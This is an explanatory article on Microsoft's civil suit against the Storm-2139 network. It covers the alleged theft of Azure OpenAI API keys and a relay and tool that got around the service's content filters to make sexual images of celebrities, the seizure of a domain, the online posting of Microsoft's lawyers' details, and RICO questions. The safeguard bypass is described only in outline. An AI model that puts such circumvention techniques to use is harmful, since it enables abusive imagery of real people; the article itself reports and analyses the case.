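# The doxxing of Microsoft's lawyers by members of Storm-2139

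## The lawsuit, the seized website and the unsealing

In early 2025, people in the online channels of an alleged cybercrime network published the names, personal information and in some cases photographs of lawyers representing Microsoft in its lawsuit against the network. Doxxing means publishing such details about someone without consent, usually to expose, intimidate or punish them. Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139 and accuses its members of using stolen credentials to enter customers' accounts with generative AI services, selling that access, and making sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft filed the lawsuit in secret in December 2024 and took over one of the network's websites before a federal court in Virginia unsealed the papers on 10 January 2025.

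Almost everything on the public record about Storm-2139 comes from Microsoft, the plaintiff. The claims below are allegations in a civil case, and none appears to have gone to trial.

### What Microsoft alleges

The case is the work of Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit (DCU), which, according to Microsoft, has fought cybercrime since 2008 with civil lawsuits, technical countermeasures and criminal referrals. The unit cannot arrest or search anyone, and it needs a judge's approval to take a domain away from a suspect or compel a hosting company to reveal who rents a server.

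According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the fullest statement of the allegations, Microsoft noticed in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' API keys to generate content that its rules prohibit. An API key is a secret string, in this case 52 random letters and numbers, that a program sends with each request to identify the customer. Whoever holds the key can run up charges on that customer's account. Microsoft concluded that thieves had taken keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

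In its amended complaint, Microsoft concedes that it does not know precisely how the defendants obtained all the keys. Seven weeks earlier, on the day of the unsealing, Steven Masada, an assistant general counsel at the DCU, had given a more definite account in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, writing that the group had exploited exposed credentials "scraped from public websites". Programmers sometimes leave working keys in code they publish, and people write tools to find them. The amended complaint mentions data breaches as another way keys leak.

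The keys gave access to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft rents out models made by OpenAI, including the image generator DALL-E. According to the amended complaint, the defendants supplied a program with a simple interface that let buyers request images without technical skill, and a relay that passed each request to Microsoft using a stolen key. The software also helped users get around the filters that block prohibited content. Microsoft says the defendants made thousands of harmful images this way, and it claims damages for at least 2,500 acts of circumvention. It says the abuse ran from July to September 2024 and stopped because it cancelled and replaced the keys.

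When the case became public in January, CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* noted that neither the complaint nor Masada's post said what the images showed. Masada's second blog post for Microsoft, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, published on 27 February 2025, described them as non-consensual intimate images of celebrities and other sexually explicit material. Microsoft kept the images, the prompts and the celebrities' names out of its filings to avoid spreading the material further. This is a sensible precaution, but it means outsiders cannot check the description.

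The same February update sorts Storm-2139 into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who modified them and supplied them to customers, often with different tiers of service and payment; and users, who made the images. The amended complaint has only two categories, "infrastructure providers" and end users. The update calls the four people it names the primary developers of the tools, and Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) and The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI tools used in celebrity deepfake scheme* followed it in calling them developers. Yet the update's own diagram lists only one of the four as a creator and the other three as providers. People can fill these roles in a supply chain without belonging to one organised group.

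### Suing people whose names are unknown

Microsoft filed its complaint on 19 December 2024 in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists it as case 1:24-cv-02323, before Judge Michael Nachmanoff. Microsoft alleged computer hacking, circumvention of copyright protections, misuse of its trademark and racketeering. It also brought two claims under Virginia law, one for trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property) and one for interference with its contracts with customers.

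Microsoft originally sued ten John Does, a placeholder name for people whom a plaintiff cannot yet name or chooses not to. Microsoft could point to the websites, stolen keys and code repositories each had used, as CyberScoop reported, but did not know who they were. It believed that at least three of them provided the service and lived outside the United States, and that the rest were customers.

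A plaintiff can't collect damages from an unnamed defendant, but suing one can help it disable the defendant's infrastructure and learn who they are. *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* (Hogan-Burney and Ramsey, 2023) gives an inside account of Microsoft's method. Amy Hogan-Burney was then a general manager in the DCU, and George Ramsey is a litigator who specialises in cybercrime. Microsoft first maps the infrastructure that the suspects depend on. It then sues "known and unknown defendants" and asks the court for orders that disable the infrastructure or transfer it out of their hands. Once the case is under way, Microsoft can use discovery, the legal process for obtaining evidence, to subpoena companies that may hold the suspects' details. Each answer can reveal another email or messaging address to pursue. If this identifies a defendant, Microsoft amends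 its complaint to name them.

Early in a lawsuit, a court can issue a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026). A judge can grant a temporary restraining order without notice to the defendants only if sworn facts show that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before they could be heard, and the plaintiff's lawyer explains in writing why notice should not be required. The order lasts at most 14 days. The judge can extend it once for the same period for good cause, but any longer extension needs the defendants' consent. A preliminary injunction can last until the case ends, but the court may issue one only after notice to the defendants. For either order, the plaintiff puts up security to compensate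 anyone found to have been wrongly restrained. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey mention sums of $50,000 to $250,000 in Microsoft's cybercrime cases.

A plaintiff seeking an order without notice asks the court to seal the file until the seizure is done, because defendants who read the complaint on the public docket could move the site to a new address or wipe the server. *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, a note by the law firm Akin, confirms that Microsoft filed the original complaint under seal. The same Virginia court's 2020 *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause re Preliminary Injunction*, issued in another Microsoft suit against John Does, is also marked as filed under seal.

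The secrecy is temporary because a preliminary injunction requires notice. Microsoft has to tell the defendants about the case within weeks if it wants to keep what it has seized. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey say that the company generally notifies defendants at the email and instant-messaging addresses they use.

### The seizure and the unsealing

Microsoft's two blog posts do not name the website it seized, describing it only as "instrumental to the criminal operation". The amended complaint identifies it as aitism.net, describes it as part of the scheme's fixed infrastructure, and asks the court to keep the domain out of the defendants' control.

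The domain's .net ending helps explain why Microsoft, a Washington State company, went to a Virginia court to sue people on several continents. Whoever controls a domain's registry entry decides which computer its visitors reach. Verisign, which has managed all .net domains since 2000, has its headquarters in Reston, Virginia, so a court there can act on the address without finding the person who registered it. Microsoft relies on this to argue that the court has jurisdiction, and adds that the scheme copied its images to a rented server, also in Virginia.

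Microsoft has not published the exact date of the seizure, but it happened between the filing on 19 December and 10 January, when Masada described it as already authorised and under way. A Microsoft spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company had a temporary restraining order and was redirecting the domain's traffic to a DCU "sinkhole", a server where investigators can study it. The court had also allowed expedited discovery, which let Microsoft start seeking evidence early, and the company had secured evidence at places that hosted other parts of the infrastructure. According to the February update, the court also granted a preliminary injunction.

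The seizure was a way to find people as well as stop them. Masada said in January that Microsoft hoped to learn who ran the operation and how it made money, and to disrupt any further infrastructure it found.

The court made the filings public on Friday 10 January 2025, according to *Microsoft Pushes To Thwart 'Scheme' To Bypass AI Security* (Grande, 2025). Microsoft had already taken control of aitism.net. The complaint described ten people by their tools and websites, without naming them, and gave the names and contact details of the lawyers who had signed it, as court filings ordinarily do. The posts about those lawyers followed.

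### Who was named, and who was not

On 27 February 2025, ten weeks after the first filing, Microsoft submitted its amended complaint and published the February update. Both give the full names of four defendants, who used the online aliases "Fiz", "Drago", "cg-dot" and "Asakuri". The table combines information from the two documents.

| Person | Apparent location | Role, according to Microsoft | Place in the amended complaint |
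|---|---|---|---|
| "Fiz" | Iran | Provider | Named; formerly Doe 1 |
| "cg-dot" | Hong Kong | Creator | Named; no earlier Doe number given |
| "Drago" | United Kingdom | Provider | Named; no earlier Doe number given |
| "Asakuri" | Vietnam | Provider | Named; no earlier Doe number given |
| Unnamed | Illinois | Supplied infrastructure | Doe 2; claims dismissed |
| Unnamed | Austria | Provider; linked to aitism.net | Doe 3 |
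| Unnamed | Florida | Not specified | No evident counterpart |
| Four people with aliases only | Not given | Users said to have made harmful images | Does 4–7 |
| Three unnamed people | Argentina, Paraguay, Denmark | Users not accused of making prohibited images | Does 8–10 |

Microsoft said in its February update that it had identified the people in Illinois and Florida but was withholding their names "to avoid interfering with potential criminal investigations". It also dropped its claims against the person in Illinois to keep the civil case from overlapping with any criminal one. It did so without prejudice, which means that it can sue the same person again later. Microsoft did not name most of the others because it was still uncertain of their true names, which it promised to add once it had admissible evidence.

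Some press coverage went further than the documents. The Record wrote of "pending" criminal investigations where Microsoft had written "potential". Microsoft said only that it was preparing referrals to law enforcement in the United States and abroad, which the authorities may decline. The Record also reported that the four named defendants and the two Americans were all among the original ten John Does. The amended complaint confirms this for "Fiz" and for the person in Illinois. It does not match the other three named defendants to any earlier number, and it calls Does 8 to 10 "newly discovered", so the December group of ten and the February group are not quite the same.

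### The case since February 2025

There appears to be no published report, up to late 2026, of a default judgment, final judgment, settlement or arrest in case 1:24-cv-02323. The only dismissal on record is of the claims against the person in Illinois. The docket may well contain unreported steps, since Law360's page for the case lists only one news story, from the day of the unsealing. The page is now titled "Does 4-10", which matches the numbering in the amended complaint and suggests that the court accepted it.

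Microsoft's own record of the case also stops at the seizure. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a Microsoft list of the DCU's major operations with entries as recent as June 2026, includes Storm-2139 under the name "FizzDogg". The entry covers the court order and the loss of revenue that Microsoft believes it caused, but reports no arrest or judgment. Other entries do report such outcomes, including arrests in Nigeria in December 2025 over a phishing service called RaccoonO365, and prison sentences of two to three years that an Egyptian court handed down in February 2026 over a similar service, Fake ONNX. Those sentences came fifteen months after the Fake ONNX seizure, so a long silence doesn't necessarily mean that the authorities have lost interest, although Microsoft evidently tends to publicise arrests and sentences when there are any.

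If the remaining defendants never respond, the case will most likely end formally in a default judgment, which a court can enter against someone who was notified of a case and did not respond. The DCU's lawsuits routinely warn defendants of this, as Microsoft did in its 2026 case over the malware families Amadey and StealC. The legal scholars Asaf Lubin and João Marinotti argued in 2021 that the company showed little interest in litigating the merits of such cases once it had its takedown. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey rejected this, saying that Microsoft spends many months in every case trying to identify and notify the defendants, and that a default judgment is a proper final disposition. In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft named four defendants within ten weeks, which it would not have needed to do if it had been interested only in the website.

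## The posting of the lawyers' names and photographs

In the February update, Microsoft said that "certain members" of Storm-2139 had "doxed" its counsel of record, the lawyers formally listed as representing it, by "posting their names, personal information, and in some instances photographs". It added that doxxing can cause real-world harm, from identity theft to harassment. Microsoft did not say how many lawyers the posts covered, what the personal information was, or when the posts appeared. It did say that the posts led to emails to the lawyers, one of which arrived on 11 January 2025. If the posts did lead to that email, they began within about a day of the unsealing.

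The update includes one screenshot of such a post, with a written description. An anonymous user of a discussion board offers pictures from the attorneys' work profiles, archived links to those profiles, and contact details from PDF documents, presumably the court filings. According to the description, the user suggests having "enough information to make cards and notes they are being watched". The user may have wanted the lawyers to know that someone was watching them, which would be intimidation, or may have been warning other people in the thread that Microsoft was reading it, as it was. The meaning of "cards" is also unclear. Among people who role-play with chatbots, a card is a file describing a character for the model to play, so this could have been a joke about turning the lawyers into chatbots.

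The message in the screenshot is anonymous, so it can't show that a member of Storm-2139 wrote it. Microsoft may have other evidence, but it has not published any.

Nearly all press coverage rests on Microsoft's update, but some outlets changed the details. Tech Monitor reported that the posts included the lawyers' "addresses", and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, carries the same text. This may be correct if it means the office addresses given in court filings, but many readers will think of home addresses, which Microsoft never said anyone had published. CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* mentioned photos of a single lawyer, "the Microsoft lawyer handling the case". Security Affairs wrote of "doxing attempts", although Microsoft described posts that had appeared. Axios and The Record kept to Microsoft's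 wording and attributed it to the company.

### What counts as doxxing

The word "doxxing" comes from "dropping dox" ("dox" is short for "documents"), a form of revenge among hackers in the 1990s that exposed people who preferred to stay anonymous. *Doxing* (Douglas, 2016), a philosophy paper, defines it as the intentional public release of someone's personal information onto the internet by a third party. Doxxing is often malicious but doesn't have to be, and Douglas's examples include journalists who revealed the people behind pseudonyms. The information also has to come with some evidence, such as a photograph or a record, which separates doxxing from gossip.

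*Doxing*, a literature review by Molas (2025), shows that scholars still disagree about what doxxing covers and when it is ethical or legal. But *Doxxing*, a survey of the research, rates Douglas's typology as the most sophisticated available. Douglas distinguishes doxxing that removes a person's anonymity (deanonymizing), obscurity (targeting) or credibility (delegitimizing).

Deanonymizing doxxing reveals who somebody is. The typical victim has been using a pseudonym, whereas Microsoft's lawyers had put their names to a federal lawsuit. Douglas extends the category to people who never tried to hide their identity, and he would include a post that connects a name to a phone number, but the court papers had already connected the lawyers' names to their numbers. The photographs showed readers what the lawyers looked like, but they apparently came from work profiles that also gave their names.

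Targeting doxxing gives out information that lets people physically find someone, such as a home or work address. An email address or phone number isn't enough. A post that copied a lawyer's contact details from a court filing could easily have included an office address, and a photograph would help a stranger recognise the lawyer there. Douglas's main example is the Nuremberg Files, a website launched in 1997 that listed American doctors who performed abortions, along with personal details about them and their families. Some of these details, such as clinic addresses, were probably already public, but Douglas argues that the site still doxxed the doctors because it presented the details in a way that encouraged harassment.

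This category fits the posts about Microsoft's lawyers best, but only if the people who posted the details did so in a similar spirit. The ambiguous remark about watching is the only published evidence that they did. Microsoft has not reported that anyone posted details of the lawyers' families or called for action against them.

Delegitimizing doxxing releases private information to damage a person's reputation. Nothing Microsoft described fits this definition. The update mentions no embarrassing material, and lawyers' work profiles are meant to make them look good. Douglas writes that delegitimizing doxxing gives harassers a supposed motive, while targeting doxxing gives them the means. People in these channels who had used the stolen keys had little need for a new motive, since the lawyers were already suing people for using them.

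### Details that were already public

The lawyers' contact details were in the unsealed complaint because federal court rules require them. Under Rule 11(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, at least one attorney of record must sign every pleading, and the paper must state the signer's address, email address and telephone number. The signature makes a particular person answerable for the filing. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, considers Rule 11 the most prominent of the several rules under which federal courts can punish lawyers for misconduct, and treats the signature as central to it. *Rule 4 Summons*, in the same rules, also requires a summons to state the name and address of the plaintiff's lawyer.

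Microsoft therefore has to give these details to the people it accuses. In the Amadey and StealC case, it published a notice giving five unidentified defendants the name and office address of the lawyer who should receive their answer. Microsoft also did not treat its lawyers' names as secret in the February update, where one of the emails it reproduced showed the recipient's name.

This gives the posters a reasonable defence. Doxxing takes away anonymity or obscurity, and a lawyer who signs a complaint has given up both in that role. People who think they may be among ten unnamed defendants have good reason to find out who is suing them, look up those lawyers' experience and discuss it. If repeating the signature block of a complaint were doxxing, a journalist who named the lawyers in a report on the case would be doxxing them too.

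But the posters published more than the signature block contained. Rule 11(a) requires contact details only for the lawyer who signs, and it does not require photographs. The user in the screenshot collected pictures, profiles and contact details in one place and linked to archived copies of the profiles, which would remain available if the lawyers took the originals down. Douglas says that doxxing can involve information that is already public but scattered or hard to find, and he compares it to building a dossier. He also notes that the person who posts the details usually stays anonymous, an imbalance that applies here.

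The dossier argument is weaker here than in most cases because the material wasn't very scattered. Anyone could have found everything the user in the screenshot claimed to have within minutes, from a court filing and a few work profiles. Whether the post was doxxing therefore depends mostly on intent. If the user meant to frighten the lawyers, "doxxing" is a fair word for posting the collection, though the case would be a mild one. The word is too strong if the user was only sharing information about the lawsuit. Microsoft's phrase "personal information" could also cover posts much worse than the one it chose to show, and posting a home address would clearly be doxxing.

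### The exposure of "Fiz" and Microsoft's naming of defendants

Other people's details also appeared online. In another screenshot from the February update, an anonymous user wrote that "Fiz" had leaked a first name through accounts on two programming sites, and joked about similar names. A second post linked to a LinkedIn profile under that name. These posts fit Douglas's definition of deanonymizing doxxing much better than the posts about the lawyers do, because they connected a pseudonym to an alleged real identity. SecurityWeek reported the two kinds of exposure together. Microsoft used "doxed" only for its lawyers and called the discussion of "Fiz" online "chatter".

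Microsoft itself then published the full names of "Fiz" and three other defendants. It also reproduced a LinkedIn profile that it attributed to "Fiz", including a place of study. Douglas's definition of doxxing doesn't require malice, so it covers Microsoft's disclosures too. The important question is whether Microsoft had a better justification than the anonymous users did.

Microsoft had a better process than the anonymous users, at least for the names. It named the defendants in a complaint signed by a lawyer, who can be sanctioned under Rule 11 if the allegations have no proper basis, and the defendants can dispute the allegations before a judge. The anonymous users faced no such checks. Microsoft also needed the defendants' names to collect damages. But it published the LinkedIn profile in a blog post, where Rule 11 doesn't apply, and left it out of the amended complaint.

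Microsoft also said it aimed to stop the defendants' conduct, dismantle their operation and deter others. Douglas accepts deanonymizing doxxing if it exposes wrongdoing that affects the public and reveals no more than necessary. He rejects targeting doxxing because it increases the risk of physical harm. His later chapter, *Doxing as Audience Vigilantism against Hate Speech*, defends some doxxing of people who spread hate speech, but not the release of every kind of identifying detail. By Douglas's standard, Microsoft can defend naming the people it was suing if its allegations are true. The LinkedIn profile is harder to defend. It had no posts or followers, so it revealed nothing about the alleged scheme, but the place of study could help a stranger find the person.

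The clearest difference is accountability, because Steven Masada of the DCU signed the update and people who object to it know whom to blame. Douglas argues that anyone who removes another person's anonymity should give up their own. But he adds that doing so doesn't make the exposure legitimate, partly because private individuals can rarely afford a legal fight with a media company. A person in Iran would find it at least as hard to fight Microsoft in court.

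For the person exposed, these differences may not matter much. A search for the name can bring up the accusation for years, whoever published it, and no court has found that the four defendants did what Microsoft alleges. A mistake would also harm someone who had nothing to do with the case. Douglas cites Dorian Nakamoto, whom *Newsweek* identified as the inventor of Bitcoin. He has always denied it, but lost his obscurity anyway. Anyone can create a LinkedIn profile in any name, and Microsoft has not publicly explained how it established that this one belongs to "Fiz".

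### Which laws could apply

The federal law that most resembles a ban on doxxing, 18 U.S.C. § 119, would probably not protect Microsoft's lawyers. It sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for publishing "restricted personal information" about a "covered person" with intent to threaten or intimidate them, or to incite or facilitate violence against them. Covered persons include federal officials, jurors, witnesses, informants and officers "in or of" a federal court. The list does not mention private lawyers in civil cases. Although lawyers are often called officers of the court, the people listed are mostly government workers or people who take part in proceedings as jurors or witnesses. Restricted information means Social Security numbers, home addresses and personal contact details, so office details from a court filing would not normally qualify, even if the victim were a covered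 person.

Broader federal laws protect private lawyers too, but they require more than publication. The stalking statute, 18 U.S.C. 2261A, can apply to online conduct intended to harass or intimidate someone if it causes substantial emotional distress or would reasonably be expected to. It requires a course of conduct, so one post would probably not be enough. Obstruction of justice under 18 U.S.C. 1503 includes using threats to impede a federal court case. A prosecutor could try to charge someone under it for seeking to scare the lawyers off the lawsuit, but would need much better evidence than the remark in the screenshot.

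Virginia has a more specific offence. The Code of Virginia's *Use of a person's identity with the intent to coerce* makes it a misdemeanour to publish a person's name or photograph together with certain identifying information, or with their home address, in order to coerce, intimidate or harass them. The identifying information is listed in the Code of Virginia's *Identity theft; penalty; restitution; victim assistance*, and includes Social Security, driver's licence and bank account numbers, passwords and electronic signatures. It does not include office addresses, work emails or work phone numbers. Lawyers sign court filings electronically, so reposting a signed page with the required intent might technically be an offence. The defence firm Katz Justice argues in *The First Amendment trumps Virginia's unconstitutional harassment statute* that the offence is unconstitutionally vague and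 broad.

Virginia also makes harassment by computer a crime. The statute, reproduced in *Virginia*, Without My Consent's guide to the state's laws, covers obscene or profane language used with intent to coerce, intimidate or harass, as well as certain threats. Contact details and photographs alone would not qualify. Virginia might also struggle to claim jurisdiction over the posts, since the posters may have been abroad and none of the office addresses in the amended complaint is in the state.

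Microsoft has not asked the court to do anything about the posts. In its amended complaint, Microsoft listed six lawyers and made seven claims, all about the alleged abuse of its AI service. It did not mention the doxxing, and the orders it requested concern the conduct described in the complaint. Microsoft has not explained the omission. It may not know who wrote the posts, and the lawyers would more naturally bring a harassment claim than Microsoft would. Microsoft said it was preparing criminal referrals, which could cover the posts, but it did not say they would.

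There appears to be no public report that any of the lawyers suffered identity theft, threats or a visit from a stranger. Microsoft mentioned these dangers only in general terms, and the only consequence it described was the emails. Victims often keep harassment private, so some incidents may have gone unreported. At least one of the six lawyers has continued this kind of work and is named as the contact in Microsoft's 2026 notice to the Amadey and StealC defendants.

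## Infighting and the emails to Microsoft's lawyers

In its February update, Microsoft said that the seizure and the unsealing led some members of Storm-2139 to "turn on and point fingers at one another". As evidence, it cited chatter in online channels it was monitoring and emails its lawyers received. It published only a small part of this evidence, and that part fits a quarrel between competing groups at least as well as a falling-out within one group.

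### Guesses about the John Does

Microsoft said people in the channels speculated about who the John Does were and about "potential consequences". It published no examples of the speculation about consequences, so it isn't clear whether people feared arrest, a claim for damages or just the loss of the image tools. Its one example of speculation about identities is the pair of posts about the real name of "Fiz". The posters did not blame "Fiz" for the abuse or say they had ever worked with "Fiz".

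Some of the guessing must have been easy, because Microsoft had described the defendants by their websites and code repositories. One repository that Microsoft ties to Doe 1 in the amended complaint has "fiz" in its address. Anyone who had used a stolen key had reason to wonder whether they were one of the ten defendants, and people who had never used the tools could have joined the guessing for fun.

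Microsoft wrote that "group members" had blamed one another and that "certain members" had doxxed its lawyers, but it attributed some of the emails to "suspected members." The channel posts it published are anonymous, and it did not explain why it was more certain about who wrote them than about who sent those emails.

Microsoft also defined membership in two ways. Its February update counts all users as members of the network, while the racketeering claim in its amended complaint leaves out the three users accused only of gaining access. Neither definition would include someone who only posted in a thread about the lawsuit.

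### The two published messages

Microsoft said its lawyers received "a variety of emails", including several in which suspected members blamed other members. It published two messages, captioned only as emails the lawyers had received, and did not say that a suspected member wrote either. CyberScoop reported that "some of those named" appeared to have contacted Microsoft, but nothing in the February update supports that.

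The shorter message is dated 11 January 2025, the day after the unsealing, and has the subject line "drago". The sender told the lawyers to look for someone called "drago", who was "using and selling Azure", and said all his information was public. The sender didn't explain how they knew this or offer more help.

The longer message is a tip about a server on Discord, a chat platform, where people were allegedly selling Azure keys. Microsoft's description gives no date, but the writer mentions the people Microsoft is "trying to sue", so the message must have come after the case became public. The writer claimed that a proxy, or relay, had more than 3,500 users. According to CyberScoop, the server offered access for over $100. The writer listed "drago", "asakuri" and a third alias, accused the people behind the proxies of stealing keys and lying about donations, and said the operation might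 be taking millions from Azure. The writer ended by warning that these people were professionals, suggesting that Microsoft consider restraining orders, and offering more information.

The writer also compared the sellers with the people Microsoft had already sued. In the lines CyberScoop quoted, the writer claimed that those "old guys" "don't even sell anything" and called the Discord operation "the real enterprise unlike the other group".

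These messages would be a sign of infighting only if participants sent them. Microsoft's account suggests that participants did so to shift blame onto colleagues, but the messages could also have come from a rival who wanted to get a competitor into trouble, a customer who felt cheated, or a bystander passing on something they had seen.

The "drago" email is too short to show who sent it. It contains nothing that required inside knowledge, and the sender said the information was public, so a bystander could easily have written it. A John Doe who wanted Microsoft to look elsewhere, or a competitor of "drago", could also have written the line "He is the guy you are looking for". A customer is the least likely sender, because the email mentions no purchase or grievance.

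The Discord tip reveals more about its writer, who knew the sellers' aliases and the size of their business. A customer could have known both, and the complaint about donations sounds like one a customer would make. Perhaps the operators had asked for donations and misused them, or had claimed that stolen keys were donated. But a customer who only wanted revenge had no need to defend the people Microsoft had already sued. A rival seller would gain from the tip, but might hesitate to tell Microsoft that selling was what made an operation worth suing.

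The writer defended the "old guys", so was most likely on their side, either as one of them or as someone who used their tools. If the writer was one of them, the tip was an attempt to shift blame onto people the writer regarded as outsiders. The offer to keep talking to Microsoft counts slightly against this, since further contact would have increased the risk of exposure. CyberScoop wrote that the senders had blamed other members "or other parties", which allows for outsiders.

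### One enterprise or two groups

The writer's division into two groups roughly matches the history of the lawsuit. Tech Monitor reported that the original complaint identified three principal individuals, presumably Does 1 to 3, who are "Fiz" and the people in Illinois and Austria. Microsoft appears to have added "Drago" and "Asakuri", whom the writer called the real sellers, only in February.

Microsoft has not clearly contradicted the writer about who sold access, either. In the amended complaint, it alleges that "Fiz", "Asakuri", "Drago", the person in Austria "and/or" "cg-dot" sold access, so it is unclear which of them it means. The person in Illinois is not on that list.

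Even so, Microsoft treats them all as one "Azure Abuse Enterprise" under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a 1970 law against organised crime. RICO makes it illegal to conduct an enterprise's affairs through a pattern of certain crimes, in this case wire fraud and fraud involving stolen access credentials. An enterprise can be a company or an "association-in-fact", a group of people who work together without forming a legal entity.

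The leading case on such groups is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United States* (2009), which involved a loose crew of thieves who broke into banks' night-deposit boxes. The crew had a core group but apparently no leader or long-term plan. The Court held, seven to two, that an association-in-fact needs a purpose, relationships among the people in it, and enough time to pursue it. The association doesn't need a hierarchy, a name, fixed roles or regular meetings.

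This standard is easy to meet, and infighting wouldn't prevent Microsoft from meeting it. The Court even accepted that a group might make decisions by "show of strength". But the members must still function as a unit. The Court said that if several people committed the same kinds of crime "independently and without coordination", proof of those crimes would not be enough to show that they were an enterprise.

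In *United States v. Pinson* (2017), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind the Virginia court, threw out a racketeering conspiracy conviction on this point, with one judge dissenting. A jury had convicted Jonathan Pinson, a South Carolina businessman, over four ventures: a university concert, the proposed sale of a resort, a diaper factory and a housing development. Pinson was the only person involved in all four, and the profits of each went only to the people in it. The court ruled that the ventures were not one enterprise because they had "different memberships, methods, and motives".

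If the writer of the Discord tip was right, Storm-2139 could have the same problem. Microsoft's best evidence of a single enterprise is the technology. The company links the person in Illinois to a proxy program and says that "Drago", "Asakuri" and "cg-dot" each had a version of it. "Fiz" allegedly supplied the image tool that worked with the proxy. But people can copy a program from a public repository without speaking to its author. The version attributed to "cg-dot" worked with Google's service, and Microsoft leaves "cg-dot" out of its list of people who broke into Azure.

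Microsoft says less about the relationships among the defendants. It alleges that each supplier provided funding, infrastructure and other support, but describes no shared profits or joint planning. Its most specific statement is that "at least two Defendants are known associates of one another", which is little evidence for an enterprise of ten people. Elsewhere in the complaint, it even writes that the lawsuit involves "some of these groups of bad actors", in the plural.

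In slides about the case, hosted by the National Conference of State Legislatures, Microsoft listed a separate job for each of four key adversaries. One managed web pages that led users to proxies, for example, and another operated a proxy. These two could have been dividing the work or running competing services.

Time is another difficulty, because RICO requires a pattern of crimes that continued or threatened to continue. In Pinson's case, the Fourth Circuit found that two and a half years of fragmented schemes were not enough, and cited an earlier case in which 17 months of fraud had also fallen short. Microsoft dates most of the abuse to less than eight weeks in 2024. It therefore relies on the threat of further crimes, arguing that the defendants would probably start again if they got new keys. It also alleges that they kept the scheme going until "at least January 2025 DATE", where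 "DATE" appears to be an unfilled placeholder.

The Discord tip both helps and hurts Microsoft's case. It is evidence of two groups, but its writer also said the selling was still going on in January 2025 or later. An anonymous message would carry little weight in court without supporting evidence. Microsoft only has to show that its account is more likely true than not, which is a lower standard of proof than prosecutors had to meet in the Boyle and Pinson cases.

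Microsoft demands triple damages under the racketeering claim, so proving a single enterprise could be worth a lot of money. If Microsoft failed to prove one, it could still pursue its six other claims against individuals for their own conduct, or try to plead two enterprises. The defendants may never respond, in which case a court considering a default judgment would generally accept the facts in the complaint but would still have to decide whether they amount to a violation.

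Microsoft later made a similar argument in its 2026 case over Amadey and StealC. It said that separate criminals had developed the two malware families, but that they used the same infrastructure and were "operating in concert". It used RICO to treat them as one conspiracy. This may well be legally sound if Microsoft can prove the coordination, but it means that people Microsoft puts in the same network may see one another as competitors, or not know one another at all.

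### Whether the doxxing led to the emails

Microsoft wrote that its lawyers received the emails "as a result" of the doxxing. This is possible, since a forum post with the lawyers' contact details would have been easier to use than a court filing. But the filing contained those details too, and the publicity gave people a reason to use them. Grande's Law360 article appeared at 10:16 pm Eastern time on the Friday of the unsealing, and the "drago" email is marked 08:25 the next morning. In that time, someone could have read the news, opened the complaint and written to a lawyer without seeing any post about the lawyers.

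Microsoft has not published an email that mentioned the posts, or one sent to an address that appeared in the posts but not in the filing. Either would support its claim that the emails came "as a result" of the doxxing. The "drago" screenshot doesn't support it, because the visible recipient is one of the lawyers listed in the amended complaint. Microsoft may also have used "as a result" loosely, to cover the whole reaction to the lawsuit. Tech Monitor reported that the emails came "in addition to" the doxxing, which doesn't imply that the doxxing caused them.

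The Record added its own claim that the doxxing "backfired", but no one has established what the posters wanted. If they wanted to frighten the lawyers and instead helped people inform on the network, the doxxing did backfire. Some of them may have shared the contact details so that people could write to the lawyers, in which case the emails were a success. If the senders took the addresses from the court papers, the doxxing did not lead to the emails, so it neither worked nor backfired.

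### Whether the tips led to new defendants

Microsoft received an email about "drago" on 11 January and named "Drago" as a defendant 47 days later. The Discord tip listed both "drago" and "asakuri", and both became defendants. The emails may have exposed them, but Microsoft has never said so.

In the amended complaint, Microsoft credits "investigation and discovery" with identifying "Fiz" and the people in Illinois and Austria, but does not explain how it found "Drago", "Asakuri" or "cg-dot". It had sources besides the tips. The seizure "provided additional evidence", according to its slides, and the court had allowed it to start discovery early. The aliases in the tips would not have been enough to name anyone in a lawsuit, because Microsoft still had to connect them to real people.

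The names in the published messages do not exactly match the list of defendants. "Cg-dot" became a defendant without appearing in either message, so Microsoft could evidently find new defendants without these two tips. The third alias in the Discord tip is not among the defendants, which suggests that Microsoft did not simply sue everyone on the writer's list. Microsoft also chose which of the various emails to publish, and it would naturally pick those about people it was about to name. This alone could explain much of the overlap.

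One detail does suggest that the writer of the Discord tip knew something useful. The writer called "asakuri" "Mr. Yae", and the slides attribute a proxy with "Yae" in its name to one of the four adversaries. Microsoft may have learned of the connection from the tip or already known about it. The tip also included a Discord ID and links to software, which investigators could have used to request account records. They are unlikely to have ignored these leads, so the tip may well have helped Microsoft build its case against "Drago" and "Asakuri", even if it was not how Microsoft first found them.

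## Whether the reaction shows disruption or deterrence

In its February update, Microsoft said the reaction "underscores the impact" of its legal action. It argued that such measures can disrupt a criminal network by seizing its infrastructure and can create "a powerful deterrent impact among its members". Microsoft has a fairly good case that it disrupted the network, though replacing the stolen keys probably did more than seizing the website. Its case for deterrence is weak, and Microsoft weakened it further in the amended complaint it filed the same day.

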